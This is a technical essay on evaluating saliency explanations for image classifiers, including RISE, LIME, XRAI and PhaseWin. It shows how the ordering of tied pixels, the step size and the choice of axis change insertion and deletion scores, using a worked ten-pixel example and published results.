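S(p) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, RISE makes a mask in three steps.

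1. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which replaces the sharp borders between cells with gradual transitions.
3. It cuts out an area of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

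RISE's order of pixels comes partly from new queries and partly from interpolation. Without the random shifts, the whole map would be an interpolation between 49 cell values. The shifts move the cells, so the classifier scores images with the borders in many different places. But there are about a thousand possible shifts, so 8,000 masks provide only about eight for each shift. Within a mask, the values of two neighbouring pixels never differ by more than about 0.03. RISE can distinguish the dog's head from its chest much more reliably than one pixel from the next. Boubekki and colleagues describe its maps as low-resolution. Petsiuk and colleagues show some maps with background noise, which remains partly because RISE samples only some of the possible masks.

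The scores are averages, not contributions. If we ran the concentrated classifier with masks that hid each of the ten pixels independently half the time, B's first pixel would score 0.75 and a pixel that contributes nothing would score 0.50. The order would be correct, but the score of 0.50 would not show that the pixel has no effect.

Random shifts work in RISE because it can add each class score directly to the pixels that the mask left visible. They don't transfer easily to LIME or KernelSHAP, which fit a linear surrogate and need the same regions in every copy so that each coefficient refers to a fixed part of the picture. Pihlgren and Främling left the shifts out of their comparison of methods for this reason.

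### Smoothing the region borders

Pihlgren and Främling adapted another part of RISE, its gradual transitions, to LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods. They blur each region's mask with a Gaussian filter, so that the fill is strongest near the centre of a hidden region and fades towards the border and beyond. Each pixel then gets a weighted average of the region scores:

wₚ = Σₛ wₛ Mₛ(p) / Σₛ Mₛ(p)

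Here wₛ is the score of region s, and Mₛ(p) is how strongly the mask of region s affects pixel p.

This is interpolation. The classifier determines the region scores, and the blurred masks can change them, but the order inside a region then depends only on distances and the scores of the surrounding regions. A pixel of B with 80 per cent of its weight from B and 20 per cent from A scores 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46, while a pixel near the centre of B, with all its weight from B, scores 0.50. The highest-scoring region therefore always has its highest pixels away from its neighbours, even if the classifier depends on something at the border, such as the outline of an ear.

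Pihlgren and Främling got better average test results with these pixel scores than with region scores. This may mean that importance often varies gradually across a picture, but it isn't evidence about the order of pixels in any particular region.

### Subdividing the regions

A method can also split a region and query the classifier on its parts. If we divide B into its first two pixels and its last three, the parts score 0.50 and 0 for the concentrated classifier, and 0.20 and 0.30 for the even classifier. Spreading each part's score equally over its pixels gives the first two pixels 0.25 each for the concentrated classifier, more than the 0.15 for each pixel of A. For the even classifier, every pixel of B gets 0.10, so A's pixels rank first. This one split places the most important pixel in the right region for both classifiers, although B's first two pixels remain tied.

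*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) prepares the possible splits in advance. Its algorithm starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that form a small, compact area of uniform colour. To explain a prediction, it starts with the whole picture and undoes these merges, splitting regions with high values first. Each split needs the class scores of two more masked images. When the query budget runs out, the algorithm divides the value of each unsplit region equally among its pixels. This in effect assumes that the classifier behaves like the even classifier inside those regions. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software follows the same procedure but cuts rectangles in half.

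Both methods calculate Owen values, a form of Shapley values for players grouped into teams. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, players 1 and 2 form one team, players 3, 4 and 5 another, and player 6 a third. The value of player 1 depends on combinations with and without player 2, while each of the other teams is included or left out as a whole. If the players are pixels, these combinations include images that show one pixel of a region and hide another, which LIME never produces. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation through several levels of regions, from a car and its background down to single pixels.

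The number of queries limits how far the splitting can go. Rashid and colleagues' recurrence gives 682 queries for splitting every region through five levels, which produces 32 regions. Splitting a 224 by 224 picture down to single pixels takes 16 levels and almost three billion queries. Their experiments used budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, so their maps have small regions where the values are high and large regions of tied pixels elsewhere.

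*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) presents h-Shap, a method that reduces computation by ignoring unimportant areas. It divides the picture into quarters, computes the Shapley value of each quarter from 16 masked images, and continues only with quarters whose value exceeds a threshold. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it can find a single relevant pixel with at most 128 queries. h-Shap assumes that an uninformative area has only uninformative parts, which suits tasks such as finding at least one infected cell in an image. The assumption fails for a region whose pixels contribute 0.50 and −0.50, which cancel, so h-Shap would discard the region. The method also gives all the relevant parts it finds the same value, so it returns an unordered set of pixels.

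### XRAI: from pixels to regions

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) uses pixel attributions to rank regions. It computes integrated gradients for every pixel and segments the picture six times at different scales, which produces many overlapping regions. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the region with the highest attribution per pixel, counting only pixels that the mask doesn't yet cover. The order in which regions enter the mask is their ranking. Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe a variant that counts the covered pixels too.

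The order comes from gradients, so XRAI needs access to the inside of the network. It runs the classifier on a series of images between the original picture and a plain black or white one, but not on images with masked regions. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) notes that other pixel attributions can replace integrated gradients in the same procedure.

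XRAI first scores every pixel, but doesn't use these scores to order the pixels inside a region. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain why with artificial classifiers for pictures of two pixels. The class score is 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and falls sharply if either changes, so both matter equally. Integrated gradients nevertheless gave one of the pixels a score of zero in some cases, because the result also depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs far from the picture. But the two scores always added up to 1. Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that totals over regions are more reliable than single-pixel scores.

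Combining pixels can also hide real differences. Suppose XRAI were given the exact pixel contributions of the ten-pixel picture and used only regions A, B and C. It would rank them by density as A (0.15), B (0.10) and C (0.067) for both the concentrated and the even classifier, whereas LIME ranks B above A. A small extra region around B's first pixel would have a density of 0.50 and enter the mask first for the concentrated classifier. In real pictures, XRAI's overlapping segmentations can provide such small regions only down to a limit, because XRAI discards segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels. Pixels that enter the mask in the same step remain tied.

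## What do insertion and deletion measure when pixels are tied?

Deletion and insertion change a picture a few pixels at a time, in the order a saliency map gives. A piecewise-constant map gives no order inside its regions, so the sorting program supplies one, and the score then depends partly on an order that isn't in the explanation. In the ten-pixel picture, reordering the tied pixels can change the deletion score of the same explanation from 0.355 to 0.595.

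### The two algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues published both tests as short pseudocode. Each test takes the classifier, the picture I, the map S and the number N of pixels to change per step. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original picture and record the class score.
2. Set the next N pixels to zero, starting with the highest values in S.
3. Run the classifier on the changed picture and record the class score.
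4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of steps completed, and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the picture. Each step replaces the next N pixels with the original ones, until the picture is complete.

The pseudocode asks for the area without naming a rule for computing it. A common choice is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For recorded scores h₀ to hₙ it gives

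area = (1/n) · [(h₀ + hₙ)/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁]

The pseudocode for insertion also appears to contain a mistake. It records the class score of the original picture first, but the curve should start with the score of the blurred copy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a program with this mistake would add at most 0.002 to the result of a test with 224 steps, but up to 0.05 with ten steps.

The paper's only instruction for choosing pixels is "According to S, set next N pixels in I to 0". This determines the order if every pixel has a different value in S. But if the 3,000 pixels of the dog's head all have the value 0.30, the instruction allows any order among them.

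The gap matters because both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on their saliency values, as *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) shows.

### Ten pixels and four deletion scores

In the ten-pixel picture, region B has the highest score (0.50), followed by A (0.30) and C (0.20). We can run deletion on the concentrated classifier, removing one pixel at each step. For this classifier, one pixel of B contributes 0.50 and B's other four pixels contribute nothing.

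This classifier adds up pixel contributions, so a pixel raises the curve by its contribution until the step that removes it. Under the trapezoid rule, the pixel that goes at step k counts fully for k − 1 steps and half for one more. With wₖ as its contribution, the score is

deletion = Σₖ wₖ (k − ½) / 10

The explanation ties the five pixels, so B's important pixel can go first or last among them. It adds 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score if it goes first and 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 if it goes last.

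| Order of removal | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, heaviest pixel of each region first | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| B, A, C, average over random orders inside regions | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| B, A, C, lightest pixel of each region first | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Perfect order of all ten pixels | 0.145 | 0.855 |

The first three rows belong to the same explanation. A random order of all ten pixels has an average deletion score of 0.50. Depending on how the program breaks ties, the explanation therefore looks clearly better than chance, slightly better or clearly worse. Even the best order within the regions is far from 0.145, because B's four empty pixels still come before both pixels of A.

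For the even classifier, which spreads each region's total equally over its pixels, every order inside the regions gives 0.475. This equals the average for the concentrated classifier because random ties remove the effect of differences inside a region. Each region then adds its total contribution multiplied by the fraction of the picture that has gone when half the region has gone:

0.50 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.475

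For a classifier that adds up pixel contributions, the insertion or deletion score, averaged over random orderings of tied pixels, depends only on the regions' order, sizes and true total contributions, which are all that the explanation covers.

An explanation with less information can get a better average deletion score. Suppose it presents A and B as a set, without showing that B scored higher. The seven pixels are now tied, so the deletion score for the concentrated classifier can be anywhere from 0.235 to 0.665. Its average improves from 0.475 to 0.45 because ranking B above A had put five pixels with an average contribution of 0.10 ahead of two with an average of 0.15.

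### Why insertion mirrors deletion here and not in real networks

In each row of the table, the two scores add up to 1. After k steps, insertion shows the k highest-ranked pixels and deletion shows the other 10 − k, so together they show every pixel exactly once. For a classifier that adds up contributions, the two class scores therefore always add up to the score of the full picture plus the score of the fully masked one, here 1 + 0. The areas under the two curves also add up to 1, so insertion gives no information beyond what deletion gives.

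This holds only if the contributions are additive and both tests use the same fill. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when all ten pixels are visible and 0 otherwise. It scores 0.05 on both tests, which looks excellent for deletion and terrible for insertion. A classifier that returns 1 when any pixel is visible, and 0 otherwise, scores 0.95 on both. The order of the pixels doesn't affect any of these scores.

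Real networks mix both kinds of behaviour. If a network can recognise a dog from either the head or the body, hiding the head lowers the score only a little, but showing only the head on a blurred background may produce a high score. So a tie rule that improves a region explanation's deletion score won't necessarily improve its insertion score.

In Petsiuk and colleagues' results for the ResNet50 network, the sum of the deletion and insertion scores also varies between methods. It is 0.816 for LIME, 0.834 for RISE and 0.800 for Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network. All three were tested on the same classifier and pictures, so a purely additive classifier would have given equal sums if deletion and insertion had used the same fill. But the paper used a constant fill for deletion and blur for insertion, which could also make the sums unequal, so these figures don't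 measure how strongly the pixels interact.

### How wide the range can be

If a classifier adds up pixel contributions and none are negative, changing the order within one region can change the deletion score by at most the region's score times one less than its number of pixels, divided by the number of pixels in the picture. For B this limit is 0.50 × 4/10 = 0.20. The concentrated classifier reaches it, so B accounts for most of the total range of 0.24. If one pixel of B contributed 0.90 and another −0.40, B's region score would be the same, but its part of the range would grow to 0.52.

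The range therefore grows with both the size and the score of a region. The dog's head has a score of 0.30 and covers 6 per cent of the photograph, so the order of its pixels can change the deletion score by at most about 0.018. The order of the background pixels can change it much more, because an explanation that returns four regions leaves 46 regions tied at zero, and the program has to order all their pixels.

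Suppose the four regions cover a tenth of the dog photograph. Hiding them lowers the class score from 0.90 to 0.20, as in the earlier example, and nine tenths of the deletion curve remains. If the score stays between 0.20 and 0 after that, the area under the rest of the curve can be anything from 0 to 0.18. The range is wider for insertion. The four regions raise the score to 0.40 and the rest of the picture raises it to 0.90, so the remaining area can be anything from 0.36 to 0.81. The result can depend more on how the software orders the background than on the four regions that LIME picked. Testing the full list of 50 region scores avoids this particular tie, which is a good reason to test that list instead of the picture that LIME displays.

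The step size also matters, because the order inside a region affects the result only if the program records a class score while the region is partly gone. By default, the Pixel-Flipping test in Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, changes one pixel per step, so removing the dog's head would take 3,000 steps. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used 224 steps of 224 pixels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. At that step size, removing the head would take about 13 steps. With steps of 5,017 pixels, a tenth of the photograph, the whole head would disappear in the first step.

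Removing more pixels per step does not reliably stop the score from depending on the order of tied pixels. If we remove the ten pixels five at a time, the deletion score is 0.50 for every order inside the regions, because B ends where the first step ends. But if we remove them two at a time, the score ranges from 0.37 to 0.63 depending on the order, which is a slightly wider range than with single pixels.

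### How software breaks ties

*Complexity*, a documentation page for PnPXAI, a toolkit of explanation methods and tests, includes source code that turns the map into one list, row by row. The code then sorts the list with a stable sort, which keeps equal values in their original order. A tied region therefore disappears from its top row downwards, and from left to right within each row. When half of the dog's head has gone, the ears and perhaps the eyes are missing, but the jaw is still visible.

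The effects of tie-breaking may not cancel out over thousands of photographs, because most photographs are the right way up. If the most informative parts of animals tend to be near the top of their regions, removing tied pixels from the top down will systematically lower deletion scores, and removing them from the bottom up will raise them.

Many programs sort with NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. Its default sort does not guarantee the order of equal values, and the algorithm it uses varies with the data type. A programmer can request a stable sort, but the order of tied pixels then depends on how the program sorts from high to low. NumPy sorts from low to high by default and gained an option for the opposite direction only in version 2.5.0, so programs commonly either sort the negated values or sort from low to high and reverse the list. With a stable sort, negating the values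 puts the top left pixel of each tied region first, while reversing the list puts the bottom right pixel first.

If the pixels of each region in the ten-pixel picture are stored with the heaviest first, sorting the negated values gives a deletion score of 0.355, the best this explanation can get. Sorting the original values from low to high and then reversing the list gives 0.595, the worst it can get. Both methods correctly sort the map from high to low.

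The rule used to calculate the area can also change the result. By default, PnPXAI divides the test into tenths, skips the point at 90 per cent and takes the plain average of the ten recorded probabilities. For the class scores of the ten-pixel picture, this average is 0.405 with the heaviest pixels first and 0.635 with the lightest first. The trapezoid rule gives 0.355 and 0.595.

Quantus lets the user set the step size, the fill, the normalisation of the map and the treatment of negative values, but its documentation for Pixel-Flipping lists no setting for ties. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the fill, normalisation and treatment of signs usually affect results significantly. They also recommend testing a random explanation as a control. This control helps a reader judge how much ties matter for region explanations. In the ten-pixel example, the random explanation averages 0.50, and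 whether LIME beats it depends on the tie rule.

### Published scores for region methods

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion in a comparison on the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They explained the most probable class for each picture and ran LIME with 1,000 masked copies per picture. They also tested a sliding window, which hides one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time, moving in steps of eight pixels.

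| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

LIME came second in all four columns. Its lead over Grad-CAM is only 0.0015 for ResNet50 deletion and 0.0018 for VGG16 insertion, and a different tie rule could plausibly reverse differences this small. RISE's lead for VGG16 deletion is 0.0034, not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0025 over its three runs. The paper gives no standard deviation for LIME, although LIME also masks its copies at random.

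RISE's lead on insertion is larger, between 0.03 and 0.05. The paper attributes LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels. The regions may have misrepresented what the network used, or they may have been accurate but scored lower because the program had to order the tied pixels inside them arbitrarily. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. For these results, the paper doesn't give the tie rule, the number of pixels per step, or how many regions had a score in LIME's maps. To find out how the program sorted tied pixels, readers have to check the evaluation notebook that Petsiuk and colleagues released with their code.

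LIME did better in one later comparison. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) explained models that score how similar two images are, using 20,000 pairs from each of two collections. They changed one per cent of the pixels per step and rescaled each pair's similarity scores to between 0 and 1. The figures below are areas multiplied by 100, for the version of each method that alters only one image of the pair.

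| Method | Animals, deletion | Animals, insertion | Fashion, deletion | Fashion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 71.7 | 76.9 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| RISE | 74.9 | 77.8 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
| Sliding window | 76.9 | 76.9 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Mask | 75.9 | 72.4 | 51.8 | 56.1 |

The Mask method learns a small area whose removal changes the output. LIME had the best deletion score on Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs, but it was the worst of the four methods on both tests on the fashion products of Polyvore Outfits. Plummer and colleagues weren't surprised by the animal result, because the segmentation can separate a body part, which the test then removes completely before moving on to the next region. They suggest that the important parts of clothes may lie along edges, such as the cut of a dress, which superpixels represent badly.

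This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against the alternative that ties caused part of the difference. The main text gives no rule for breaking ties. Scoring the same maps with several pixel orders inside the regions would show how much of LIME's 3.2-point lead on animals depends on the order. The results do show that the ranking of LIME and RISE can change with the pictures and the model, and can differ between insertion and deletion.

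Readers who compare scores across publications also need to check what each one means by "insertion" and "deletion". In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) include among the deletion methods a test that removes features one by one and computes the correlation between their importance and the model's performance. Unlike an area under the curve, a correlation depends on the sizes of the importance values. Their example of an insertion method adds features in order of increasing importance, while the one in the RISE paper adds the most important pixels first.

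More recent work doesn't always rely on the sorting program to break ties. The second estimate that Danese and colleagues use for tied patches makes the order of the patches reproducible, but the pixels inside a patch remain tied.

### Four remedies and their costs

**Random ties.** A tester can shuffle the pixels inside each tied region, repeat the test and report the average. In the ten-pixel example, single shuffled runs average 0.475 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and averaging 20 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.016. With 224 steps, 20 runs need almost 4,500 classifier queries per picture. For a real network, shuffling also changes what the test measures. Breaking ties row by row cuts a solid piece out of the dog's head, while a shuffled order covers the head in scattered dots. Masking pixels independently like this can change the class score sharply, so the shuffled average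 may reflect the network's reaction to speckled pictures more than the quality of the explanation.

Reporting the scores from the best and worst orders of pixels within the regions would show directly how much ties matter. A program can try all 1,440 possible orders for the ten-pixel picture, but a real photograph has too many to try. The lowest and highest scores from a sample of orders will usually understate the range.

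We can get a wider but much cheaper range by recording the class score only when whole regions have gone. In the example, the scores are 1.00, 0.50, 0.20 and 0 after 0, 50, 70 and 100 per cent of the pixels. If removing pixels never raises the class score, the curve between two of these points must stay between their heights. The lowest and highest possible areas are

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.29

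0.5 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.66

This range runs from 0.355 to 0.595 and takes only four queries to compute. The assumption behind it can fail, because removing a distracting part of the picture sometimes raises a network's score. The true curve can then leave the range.

A tester can also run deletion twice, once with the most important parts first and once with the least important first, and subtract the first area from the second. PnPXAI offers a test of this kind. Its stable sort keeps the same order inside a tied region in both runs, so an order that happens to remove heavy pixels early lowers both areas. With the trapezoid rule, the difference in the ten-pixel example is 0.405 − 0.355 = 0.05 if the heaviest tied pixels go first and 0.645 − 0.595 = 0.05 if the lightest do. The effect of ties cancels completely for any classifier that adds up contributions, but may cancel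 only partly for real networks. Even in the example, PnPXAI's own averaging gives 0.05 in one case and 0.01 in the other because it skips one point. The test also takes twice as many queries, and its result isn't comparable with published deletion scores.

The most direct solution is to remove one complete region per step, so that the program never orders the pixels inside it. With 50 regions, this takes 51 queries. If the horizontal axis shows the fraction of pixels removed, the trapezoid rule gives 0.475 for the ten-pixel example, the same as the average over random ties, without any shuffling or speckled pictures. Regions with equal scores are still tied, so if an explanation gives nonzero scores to only four of the 50 regions, the tester needs a rule for ordering the other 46. The curve also has few points, and straight lines replace the measurements that would have been taken partway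 through a region. Its score therefore isn't comparable with that of a pixel map tested in hundreds of small steps.

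## How can insertion and deletion be run region by region?

Removing or restoring one whole region per step avoids tied pixels, but the tester still has to decide how far each step moves along the horizontal axis. This choice can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

### One region per step

Deletion works as it does for pixels, except that each step covers the remaining region with the highest score. Insertion starts with the fully masked picture and restores the regions in the same order.

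Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed an early test of this kind, *IROF* ("iterative removal of features"). They split each picture with SLIC, a segmentation program that groups pixels by colour and position into compact regions, and replaced the regions one by one with the mean colour of the dataset. They divided every class score by the score of the original picture, so that all curves start at 1, and reported the area above the curve instead of below it. A deletion score of 0.40 on such a curve is therefore an IROF score of 0.60, and higher IROF scores are better. Like Pihlgren and Främling, they argued that losing a single pixel changes little, in their case because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated.

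### Fraction of the area or fraction of the regions

The horizontal axis can show the fraction of the image's area removed, so larger regions produce wider steps, or the fraction of regions removed, so all steps are equally wide. IROF uses the number of regions.

In the ten-pixel picture, the region scores give the order B (0.50), A (0.30), C (0.20). The class score falls from 1.00 to 0.50, 0.20 and 0. On the area axis the steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 wide, and the trapezoid rule gives

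0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.475

On the count axis each step is a third wide, which gives

(0.75 + 0.35 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40

Ranking the regions by density gives a different order: A (0.15 per pixel), B (0.10), C (0.067). Deleting them in this order lowers the class score from 1.00 to 0.70, then 0.20, then 0.

| Order of the regions | Deletion, area axis | Deletion, count axis | Insertion, area axis | Insertion, count axis |
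|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (by region score) | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| A, B, C (by region density) | 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.575 | 0.533 |

The density order does better on both insertion and deletion when the horizontal axis is area, but worse on both when it is the number of regions, even though the classifier, regions and fill are the same.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, define the area under the insertion curve with an explicit weight for each region:

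AUC(π) = Σₜ (a_πₜ / A) · G(Pₜ)

Here π is the order of the regions, a_πₜ is the area of the region restored at step t, A is the total area, and G(Pₜ) is the class score when the first t regions are visible. The formula multiplies each step's width by the class score at the end of the step, while the trapezoid rule uses the average of the scores at the start and the end. For the ten-pixel picture, the formula gives 0.71 for B, A, C and 0.76 for A, B, C. Both values are 0.185 higher than in the table, so the comparison between the orders doesn't change.

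If all regions have the same area, the formula becomes a plain average of the class scores, which is equivalent to using the count axis. Gu and colleagues use this simpler form in their proofs and in an appendix on response curves, so anyone comparing new results with theirs should check the code to see which form produced the published numbers.

### Why the area axis rewards density

We can see where the difference comes from by swapping two neighbouring regions in the removal order. Suppose region i contributes wᵢ to the class score and takes up a fraction aᵢ of the axis, and region j contributes wⱼ and takes up aⱼ. If i goes first, j's contribution stays in the class score while i disappears, which adds wⱼaᵢ to the area under the curve. If j goes first, the extra area is wᵢaⱼ. The rest of the curve is the same in both cases. Removing i first is therefore better if

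wⱼaᵢ < wᵢaⱼ, which is the same as wᵢ/aᵢ > wⱼ/aⱼ

On the area axis, wᵢ/aᵢ is proportional to the region's density. On the count axis, all widths are equal, so only each region's total contribution matters. Removing A before B changes the deletion score by 0.50 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 0.5 = −0.05 on the area axis and by (0.50 − 0.30)/3 = +0.067 on the count axis, as in the table. The argument is exact for classifiers that add up contributions and approximate for real networks.

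LIME's coefficients estimate what a whole region contributes, so they rank regions by their totals. Suppose the dog's head scores 0.30 with 3,000 pixels and the foreleg scores 0.08 with 500. LIME puts the head first, but the foreleg should go first on the area axis because it has the higher density, 0.00016 per pixel against 0.00010. LIME therefore loses a little on the area axis even if all its region scores are perfect.

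A tester can correct this by dividing each region's score by the number of pixels in the region before sorting. The count axis needs no correction, but its result depends on how the segmentation divides the unimportant parts of the picture. If the segmentation cuts the lawn into forty regions instead of ten, removing the dog takes up a smaller share of the axis and the deletion score falls. The area axis doesn't have this problem, and it matches the axis of the pixel tests.

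If all regions are the same size, there is no need to choose between score and density or between the two axes, because score and density give the same order and both axes give the same result. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use such regions in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, where they rank regions to find out, for example, whether a classifier relies on features linked to a patient's sex. One of their three ways of dividing a picture is a regular grid of equal-sized blocks. The drawback is that the blocks ignore the outlines of objects.

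### Negative scores

Regions with negative scores, such as the fence with −0.20 in the dog photograph, should be inserted or deleted last. If the regions' effects are additive, deleting the head and then the chest lowers the class score from 0.90 to 0.60 and then to 0.48. A program that sorts by absolute value instead deletes the fence after the head, and the class score rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

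Published pictures of LIME's results make it easy to overlook the signs of the weights. A figure in *Inpainting Insights* (2026) shows the ten regions with the largest absolute weights. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes a display with green for the highest positive weights and red for the highest negative ones. A tester who copies the highlighted regions from such a picture needs their signs too. IROF discards the signs because it ranks each region by the mean absolute relevance of its pixels. A region with pixel contributions of 0.50 and −0.50 therefore ranks near the top, although hiding it changes nothing.

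Negative regions affect the shape of the curves even when the order is correct. An insertion curve can rise above the class score of the full picture before the last regions lower it. Gu and colleagues report this peak as a separate measure, the average highest score.

### Regions without a score and pixels without a region

Regions with a score of zero belong between the positive and the negative ones. If they really have no effect, their order doesn't matter. But many zeros mean only that the method left a region out, as LIME does when it selects four of 50 regions. The tester can then remove the 46 remaining regions in one step and draw a straight line across the gap. In the earlier example, the four regions cover a tenth of the photograph, hiding them lowers the class score to 0.20, and showing only them gives 0.40. The straight line adds 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 to the deletion score and 0.9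 × 0.65 = 0.585 to the insertion score, so almost the whole insertion score would come from the line and not from measurements.

If an explanation identifies only the top k regions, it is better to stop the test after those k. If the regions are ordered, the tester gets a curve with k + 1 points. If they are an unordered set, the tester can usefully measure the class score twice, once with the set hidden and once with only the set visible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) treats the usual removal test as a series of such sets, one for each k. The least-relevant-first version of that test can't be run on a top-k explanation, which doesn't identify the least relevant regions.

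Comparing methods at the same number of regions, k, isn't always fair, because one method's regions may be larger than another's. Suppose one explanation of the ten-pixel picture returns only B and another returns only A. Hiding B removes half the picture and lowers the class score by 0.50, while hiding A removes a fifth and lowers it by 0.30. Reporting the hidden area next to the score drop lets readers compare the two explanations.

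Some segmentations don't cover the whole image. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned documents. In one version, the only regions were the boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the words, so the margins and other blank paper belonged to no region. Another version added one region covering the rest of the page.

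| Regions | Insertion | Deletion | Fit of the surrogate (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes only | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.557 |
| Text boxes and the rest of the page as one region | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.571 |

The surrogate fitted the classifier about equally well in both versions, but the test results differed widely. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* used black as the fill, so hiding the additional region blackens most of the page, and insertion then starts from an entirely black picture. If the leftover pixels stay visible instead, insertion starts from a page that still has its white paper and layout. The explanations also differ between the rows, so the leftover pixels may not account for the whole gap, but anyone publishing a score should state whether those pixels stayed visible, stayed hidden or formed a region. Achara and colleagues avoid the question by requiring every pixel to belong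 to exactly one region.

### The same regions for every method

To compare LIME with a gradient method, the tester can give both the same regions. This common-partition protocol has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into regions once, before computing any explanation.
2. Run region methods directly on these regions, and combine the pixel scores of other methods into one score per region.
3. Sort the regions separately for each method.
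4. Replay every order with the same fill, the same class score and the same axis.

All methods then have the same number of steps, and no method's score depends on how a program sorts tied pixels. Scores from different segmentations still aren't comparable.

The second step involves an easily missed choice between summing and averaging the pixel scores in each region. Suppose a pixel method finds the exact contribution of each pixel in the ten-pixel picture. The sums are 0.50 for B, 0.30 for A and 0.20 for C, which gives the order B, A, C. The means measure contribution per pixel, or density, and give the order A, B, C. In a piecewise-constant LIME map, every pixel already has the full score of its region, so the mean equals the region score and the order is B, A, C. A program that averages both maps therefore ranks regions by density for the pixel method and by total contribution for LIME.

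IROF averages the pixel scores in each region and uses an axis that counts regions. In this example, LIME would get a deletion score of 0.400 and the perfect pixel map 0.467. Lower is better, so the less detailed explanation would score better. On an area axis, the pixel map would score better, with 0.425 against 0.475. Both explanations are correct, and neither result reflects their quality. For a fair comparison, the tester should sum the pixel scores in each region if the axis counts regions. If the axis shows area, the tester should average them and divide LIME's scores by the region sizes.

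LIME did poorly in Rieger and Hansen's experiments. For a network that classifies skin diseases, it had an IROF score of 23.2, compared with 19.2 for a random order and 35.3 for SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the picture. A plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network, reached 30.3. Rieger and Hansen attribute LIME's strongly varying results to its random sampling. The choice of regions may also have contributed. If LIME scored quickshift regions, its default, averaging those scores over SLIC regions would have mixed the scores of several quickshift regions.

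### Greedy search and PhaseWin

A region order can also come from a direct search. Greedy search starts with an empty set and tries each remaining region as the next one. It keeps the region that raises the following quantity most, and repeats this until it has ordered all of them:

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

X is the set of regions chosen so far, and U is the set of all regions. G(X) is the class score when only X is visible, and G(U) − G(U∖X) is the drop in score when X is hidden. A good set should be enough to support the classifier's answer on its own, and hiding it should lower the class score.

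For a classifier that sums contributions, including a region raises F by twice its contribution, whatever else is in the set. Greedy search therefore returns the order B, A, C, as LIME does. The two orders can differ when regions interact, because greedy search measures each region's effect when added to the regions already chosen, while LIME averages its effect over random sets of other regions.

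The search needs two queries for each candidate, one with the set visible and one with it hidden, so ordering n regions takes n(n + 1) queries, or 2,550 for 50 regions. Gu and colleagues' PhaseWin algorithm avoids most of the repeated scoring by working in phases. In each phase, it scores all remaining regions once and accepts the best. It shortlists regions whose gain is close to the best one, leaves weaker ones for the next phase, and discards the weakest. It then rescores only regions near the top of the shortlist until their gains become too small and a new phase begins.

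Gu and colleagues used the common-partition protocol to compare the methods on ImageNet. They requested 50 SLIC regions per picture and used 5,000 correctly classified pictures for each model. The models included ResNet-101 and CLIP ViT-L/14, which classifies a picture by matching it with written class names. The HSIC method in the table measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the class score.

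| Method | CLIP: insertion | CLIP: deletion | CLIP: queries | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion | ResNet-101: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
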